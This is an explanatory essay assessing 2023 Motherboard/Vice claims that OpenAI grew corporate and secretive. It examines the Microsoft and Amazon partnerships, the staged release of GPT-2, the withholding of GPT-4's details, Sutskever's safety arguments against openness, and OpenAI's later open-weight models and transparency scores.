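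Motherboard was therefore right that Bing had used a form of GPT-4 in 2022, though only in a small trial. Its complaint that Bing received the model before the public is fairly minor, since Microsoft was a commercial partner. The missing safety review is much more serious. *The New Yorker* reported that Altman did not mention it to OpenAI's nonprofit board during many hours of briefings. OpenAI also warned Microsoft that the early model might give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers in Bing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway, and OpenAI did not stop it from doing so.

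### Microsoft's ethics team

Motherboard's other claim about Microsoft, that cutting the ethics and society team had left the company "without a dedicated responsible AI team", is wrong as written. Microsoft also had an Office of Responsible AI, which had published a 27-page document in 2022, as Semafor noted in its coverage of Sydney. In April 2023, a month after Motherboard's article, Microsoft (2023) published an account of its responsible-AI work on the new Bing, including how Bing based its answers on search results.

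The cut could still have done harm, because an office that sets rules can't replace staff who help product teams follow them. The Indian trial is a good reason to doubt that formal procedures were enough, since Microsoft ran it while the company still had both the office and the ethics team.

### Whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI

Musk tweeted in February 2023 that Microsoft "effectively controlled" OpenAI. Altman answered on a podcast the next month, "We're not controlled by Microsoft. Microsoft doesn't even have a board seat on us" (Fortune, 2023). Nadella called Musk's claim "factually not correct" and pointed to the nonprofit board. In announcing the January deal, OpenAI had written that the nonprofit still governed the company and that Microsoft's money would let it continue its "independent research".

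Altman was right about the board seat, but Brockman had said in 2019 that Microsoft was entitled to one and had chosen not to take it. The board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 was better evidence of OpenAI's formal independence. The directors did not need Microsoft's permission, and the decision reportedly surprised Nadella. Microsoft then offered Altman a job running a new in-house laboratory, which gave him and his supporters somewhere to go and weakened the board's position.

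Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified in Musk's lawsuit in 2026 that Nadella had described Microsoft during the crisis as "below them, above them, around them". She took this to mean complete control, according to The Verge's *Zilis said that the fallout from Altman’s 2023 ouster changed her view* (2026). Zilis has children with Musk and has worked as an executive at his company Neuralink, so she was hardly a neutral witness. Nadella's words could also describe a supplier and licensee that OpenAI depended on but that had no power to give it orders.

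Microsoft's influence over research was subtler. Former employees told Kahn that pressure to work on language models grew after the 2019 investment, partly because those models could make money soon. Altman and Sutskever replied that language models were the most promising route to AGI, though Sutskever conceded that the partnership had created an "expectation that we do need to make some kind of a useful product". Brockman argued that the partnership had made OpenAI less commercial than it would otherwise have been, because Microsoft already employed the thousands of salespeople OpenAI would have needed to hire. The partnership could plausibly have had both effects. The success of language models since then suggests that OpenAI had good scientific reasons to focus on them, regardless of what Microsoft wanted.

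### From one partner to several

OpenAI began to loosen the arrangement in 2025. That summer it agreed to run services on Google's cloud, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). Two new agreements followed, and Microsoft (2025) and Microsoft (2026) set out the main terms:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft's licence to models and products** | Runs to 2032; exclusive until AGI | Runs to 2032; not exclusive |
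| **Where OpenAI can sell** | API products on Azure only, with an exception for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, normally on Azure first |
| **OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft** | Until an expert panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap |
| **Microsoft's revenue share to OpenAI** | Continues | Ended |

In October 2025 Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The technology analyst Zeus Kerravala told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft had traded a cloud exclusivity it was "struggling to meet anyway" for long-term access to OpenAI's technology.

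Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology has expanded since 2019. Its original commercial rights stopped at AGI, and Brockman defended the partnership by arguing that licensing earlier technology would pay for OpenAI's mission. Since October 2025, Microsoft's rights have included models developed after AGI, subject to unspecified "safety guardrails". OpenAI gained commercial freedom but gave up its clearest contractual protection against a large company profiting from AGI.

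Amazon became OpenAI's other major partner. In February 2026, as part of the deal behind Amazon's $50 billion investment, OpenAI made Amazon's cloud the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, its platform for managing AI agents, and planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. Microsoft considered suing over the deal, according to Quartz (2026), but settled for the new terms in April. The *Financial Times* reported that by July Amazon had completed its investment and held roughly 5% of OpenAI.

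Microsoft remains a much larger shareholder. In April 2026, The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* still listed its stake as 27%. But OpenAI's March funding round had diluted existing owners, and if Microsoft's stake shrank in proportion to the Foundation's, it would now be about 23%.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft have kept growing even though Microsoft has lost its exclusive rights. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including revenue-share payments, according to Prior (2026) in the *Foreign Policy Journal*. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that it recorded another $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of its total revenue. Microsoft now depends on OpenAI too, with around 70% of its AI revenue coming from the company, according to Corden (2026) of Windows Central.

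OpenAI depends less on Microsoft than it did when Motherboard wrote in February 2023, because it can now buy computing and sell its products elsewhere. But it depends more on large technology companies as a group. Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia now both invest in OpenAI and supply its computing, as Microsoft has done since 2019. With several suppliers, OpenAI can more easily refuse any one of them, but they all profit when it buys more computing, and it needs revenue to pay them. "Corporate" describes OpenAI better in December 2026 than it did in February 2023, though Microsoft is now a smaller part of the reason.

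## The charge that OpenAI became secretive

"Closed-source" is the vaguest word in Xiang's headline. For ordinary software it means that a company keeps its source code private. A language model also has weights, training data and a method of training, and Motherboard's sources wanted to know how much energy and human labour had gone into it as well. A company can publish some of these and keep the rest. OpenAI chose a different combination for each of three models:

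| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Code** | Some in February, more with the full model in November | None | None, except a framework for testing models |
| **Weights** | All four sizes by November | None | None |
| **Training data** | A description and a sample | Sources and proportions, with two book collections only named | Two broad categories |
| **Methods** | A technical paper | Size, architecture and main training settings | Type of model and general approach |
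| **Energy and labour** | No figures in the announcement | Energy measurements, in 2021 | None |

GPT-3 complicates Motherboard's charge of secrecy. OpenAI withheld the code and weights, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave the model's size (175 billion weights), its architecture and the make-up of its training data. About 60% of the data came from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 22% from a collection built by following web links. Two book collections, "Books1" and "Books2", supplied 8% each, but the paper does not identify the books. It also reports that a bug left some test questions in the training data and that retraining the model would have cost too much. OpenAI later supplied measurements for *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), which put GPT-3's training at 1,287 megawatt-hours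 of electricity and 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

Xiang wrote that after GPT-2 OpenAI kept the hype but "nixed the openness". OpenAI did withhold GPT-3's code and weights, but it was much more open about the science. Xiang also misread one of OpenAI's reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API, calling it "a stated bias toward helping large companies". OpenAI had said that the models were so big and expensive to run that only large companies could use them directly, and that it hoped an API would make them accessible to smaller ones.

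### The release of GPT-2

Xiang's account of GPT-2 has the dates wrong. She writes that OpenAI first withheld the model and then released it "three months later". In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published on 14 February 2019, the company released a small version of about 124 million weights. It held back the training data, the training code and the weights of the full model, which had 1.5 billion. It then released larger versions in stages:

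- In May 2019 it released a version with about 355 million weights and part of the training data.
- In August it released a version with 774 million weights.
- In November it released the full model, with code.

The three-month figure matches only the May release, a model less than a quarter of the full size. The full model was released after nine months. Xiang also quotes OpenAI calling its release "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI", but those words come from an August update, when the full model was still unreleased. They refer to OpenAI's policy of releasing models in stages and sharing them with selected partners.

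OpenAI used the delay to study the risk. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Cornell researchers asked people how credible they found its output, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the smaller version released in August. OpenAI cited this small difference when it released the full model, and wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding the weights was having less and less effect.

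OpenAI gave a safety reason for withholding the model, collected evidence on that reason, and released the model when it had weakened. Some critics dismissed this as a publicity stunt, and OpenAI did get publicity from it, but its record here is better than Xiang's article suggests.

### Motherboard's article on GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a 98-page paper, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on publicly available and licensed data and then on human feedback. Citing competition and safety, it gave no details of the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method.

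Much of the paper reports test results and discusses risks. Its main scientific result is that OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing or less. OpenAI fitted a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, in which L is the model's error, C is the computing used in training and c is the error that no amount of computing would remove. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final error. But OpenAI's graph showed computing only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and the paper did not give the values of a, b and c, so outsiders could see that the method worked but could not check or reuse it.

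Vice called GPT-4 OpenAI's "most secretive release thus far", and the comparison with GPT-3 supports this. Vice also complained that OpenAI had listed only itself as the author, but the paper credits individual contributors at the end. It described OpenAI's founding principles as those of an "open-source entity", which goes beyond OpenAI's promise to encourage researchers to publish.

The article is still better than Xiang's because it quotes people with specific reasons for wanting the missing information. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI was concerned about bias. He argued that a model's behaviour reflects its training data, so people need to know about that data to judge where they should not use the model. Vice quoted this point but left out his evidence. In Schmidt (2023), *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, he recalled that OpenAI had chosen web pages for GPT-2 partly by Reddit users'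 votes and had used the same collection as a standard for filtering GPT-3's data. Nomic had mapped a public re-creation of the GPT-2 collection, and Schmidt wrote that it was "crazy easy" to find awful material in it. Nobody outside OpenAI could examine GPT-4's training data this way.

Researchers can test a finished model for bias without seeing its data, but they will find only the faults they think to look for. Schmidt compared GPT-4 to a driverless car that had never trained in snow. A buyer who knew the training had not included snow would know to test the car in it.

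Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face objected that as a scientist she could not rely on results she could not "verify or replicate". Her point about verification is the stronger one, because few laboratories could have afforded to replicate GPT-4 even with full instructions. GPT-4's exam scores, for example, depend on whether the questions were in its training data. OpenAI reported that a minority of them were, reran each exam without those questions, and published the lower of the two scores. It also found that parts of BIG-bench, a well-known set of tests, had accidentally entered the training data, and dropped those results. These checks were good practice, but only OpenAI could carry them out.

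Luccioni also wanted to know about the people who rated and labelled GPT-4's outputs, and about the emissions from training it. OpenAI had provided energy measurements for GPT-3 only two years earlier, so it knew how to produce them.

Other critics objected to OpenAI presenting a product as research. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thought calling the paper a "technical report" was misleading because it had no technical details, and he expected other companies to follow OpenAI into a "proprietary" phase. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, accepted that a company may keep its methods from competitors, but he worried that outside researchers would have no way to propose a fix if GPT-4 went wrong.

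Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech rejected OpenAI's safety reason altogether. He tweeted that OpenAI was doing nothing that others with the resources could not do and was "just protecting their place in the market". These two claims are slightly in tension, because secrecy protects a company's market position only briefly if any rich company can catch up. But secrecy would not do much for safety either if others could soon build an equivalent model.

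### Sutskever's defence

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, largely agreed with Riedl about the motive. The day after the release, he told The Verge in an interview that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). Vice quoted other parts of the interview but not this admission, which would have been the best evidence in its article.

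Sutskever expected the balance to change because models were becoming more powerful, and he argued that at some point it would be easy to do great harm with one. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He predicted that in a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise".

He gave the argument in more detail in a Stanford talk that April, recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023). In a clip from STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, he granted that open AI would prevent a few companies from concentrating power, and that there were "near-term commercial incentives" against openness. His objection was about a future AI so capable that a user could simply tell it to carry out dangerous biological work on its own.

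That is a serious argument for withholding weights. Anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and its maker can't recall it. With an API, the maker keeps control of the model. The argument partly applies to training methods too, since a hostile group with enough chips could copy them.

The argument barely applies to training data. Someone with a list of GPT-4's sources would still need the computing power and expertise to train a model on them. OpenAI had published such a list for GPT-3 while withholding the weights, so it could evidently release one without the other. The argument applies even less to energy and labour costs. A competitor might use an energy figure to estimate how much computing power OpenAI had used, but that is a commercial objection to publishing the figure.

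When Vincent asked about the training data, Sutskever also gave a commercial reason for keeping it private. "Training data is technology," he said, and OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of weights. Sutskever did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

Schmidt suspected that OpenAI was hiding the data partly to avoid copyright suits. Artists had sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, after searching its public training dataset for their own pictures. The risk of expensive lawsuits gives companies a reason to keep quiet about their sources, though Sutskever's silence proves nothing about GPT-4. Anthropic has since paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, as *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues,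 2025) notes.

People who suspect that a company has used their writing or personal details to train its models cannot easily confirm it while the company keeps its data sources private. In June 2023 Motherboard reported on a proposed class action that sought $3 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft for allegedly training models on personal information taken from the internet. The plaintiffs withdrew the suit that September, before the court had ruled on its merits.

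Motherboard returned to the safety argument two weeks after its GPT-4 article. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, had published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that exaggerating AI's dangers would probably lead companies to lock down their models further, "making it harder to address risks". He had a point about incentives, since a company can cite a distant catastrophe to justify secrecy it wants for commercial reasons. But the danger may still be real, so it is better to ask which information would increase it if released.

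Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details but that companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. She wanted independent third parties to have a larger role. OpenAI had promised in the GPT-4 paper to support independent auditing and to give some outsiders further technical details.

### Sutskever's 2016 email

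Sutskever had doubts about openness long before GPT-4. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's founding, he emailed Musk, Altman and Brockman about an article on the dangers of open AI. He wrote that in the article's scenario, where AI improves very suddenly and safe systems are harder to build than unsafe ones, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a huge amount of hardware.

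He concluded that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. He said the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied, "Yup."

OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024 to answer Musk's lawsuit. The main text of its post ended the quotation with an ellipsis after "science". In the omitted words, Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy for the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic. The email supports that reading, though a founder can want to attract good researchers and also believe that publishing is useful.

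The email helps OpenAI against Musk, who had agreed with it. It also shows that Sutskever did not invent the safety argument to protect GPT-4's sales. It is much less useful as an answer to Motherboard, because OpenAI had told the public in December 2015 that it would strongly encourage researchers to publish, and nobody outside could have known that its research director already expected this to end. "We were wrong" is also an odd way to describe a policy that Sutskever had privately considered temporary from the start.

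### OpenAI's openness since 2023

Altman later conceded part of the charge. Answering questions on Reddit on 31 January 2025, he wrote that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). Days earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled investors with a cheap and capable open-weight model. Altman added that "not everyone at OpenAI shares this view", a caveat that appears directly under the headline of Tangermann's *Sam Altman Regrets Ditching Open Source*.

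That August OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. They are fairly well documented. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the European Union's AI Act. Both gpt-oss models scored 31 out of 42, against an average of 26.9. The highest score, 38, went to Apertus 70B, from a Swiss public consortium that also released the model's training data and code.

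Few developers go that far. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). None came with the account of training data requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Releasing downloadable weights would address some of Motherboard's complaints but not Schmidt's.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies on 100 items covering how they build, release and monitor their main models. Its results for OpenAI look less damning at first than Motherboard's article would suggest. Fortune (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 48 in the first edition, when the average was 37 and the best score was 54. The index gives credit for things like usage policies and risk testing, so a company can score quite well while hiding how it trained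 its model.

OpenAI scored 35 in the December 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, down 14 points in a year. Some of the fall was because Wan and colleagues had changed the items and made several harder, but OpenAI also dropped from second in 2023 to fifth among the six companies in all three editions. It received no points for basic information about o3, the 2025 model that was scored, such as its size and architecture. Anthropic, which has similar commercial and safety concerns, disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did and more.

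OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, have much the same gap. The GPT-5 card, from August 2025, contains many pages of safety tests but describes the training data only broadly, as material from the public internet, partners, users, and human trainers.

OpenAI has done more about auditing. On 16 November 2026 it announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the results. The arrangement is close to what Whittlestone asked for in 2023. It could address some of Falcon's worries about safety, but writers will not learn from it whether OpenAI trained on their books.

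Sutskever's prediction about openness has failed so far. Altman moved towards open weights, Chinese laboratories have continued to publish their models' weights, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it. Open-weight models have stayed close to the best closed ones. In September 2026 Mozilla estimated that they were about 4.4 months behind, based on METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. It also cited the research group Epoch AI, which put the average gap at about four months.

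Sutskever may yet be right about the danger, which grows as the models improve. But when a comparable open-weight model appears within months, a company that withholds its own weights can only delay misuse, and keeping its training data secret does not prolong the delay. The delay may still be useful if people use it to fix vulnerable software or prepare other defences.
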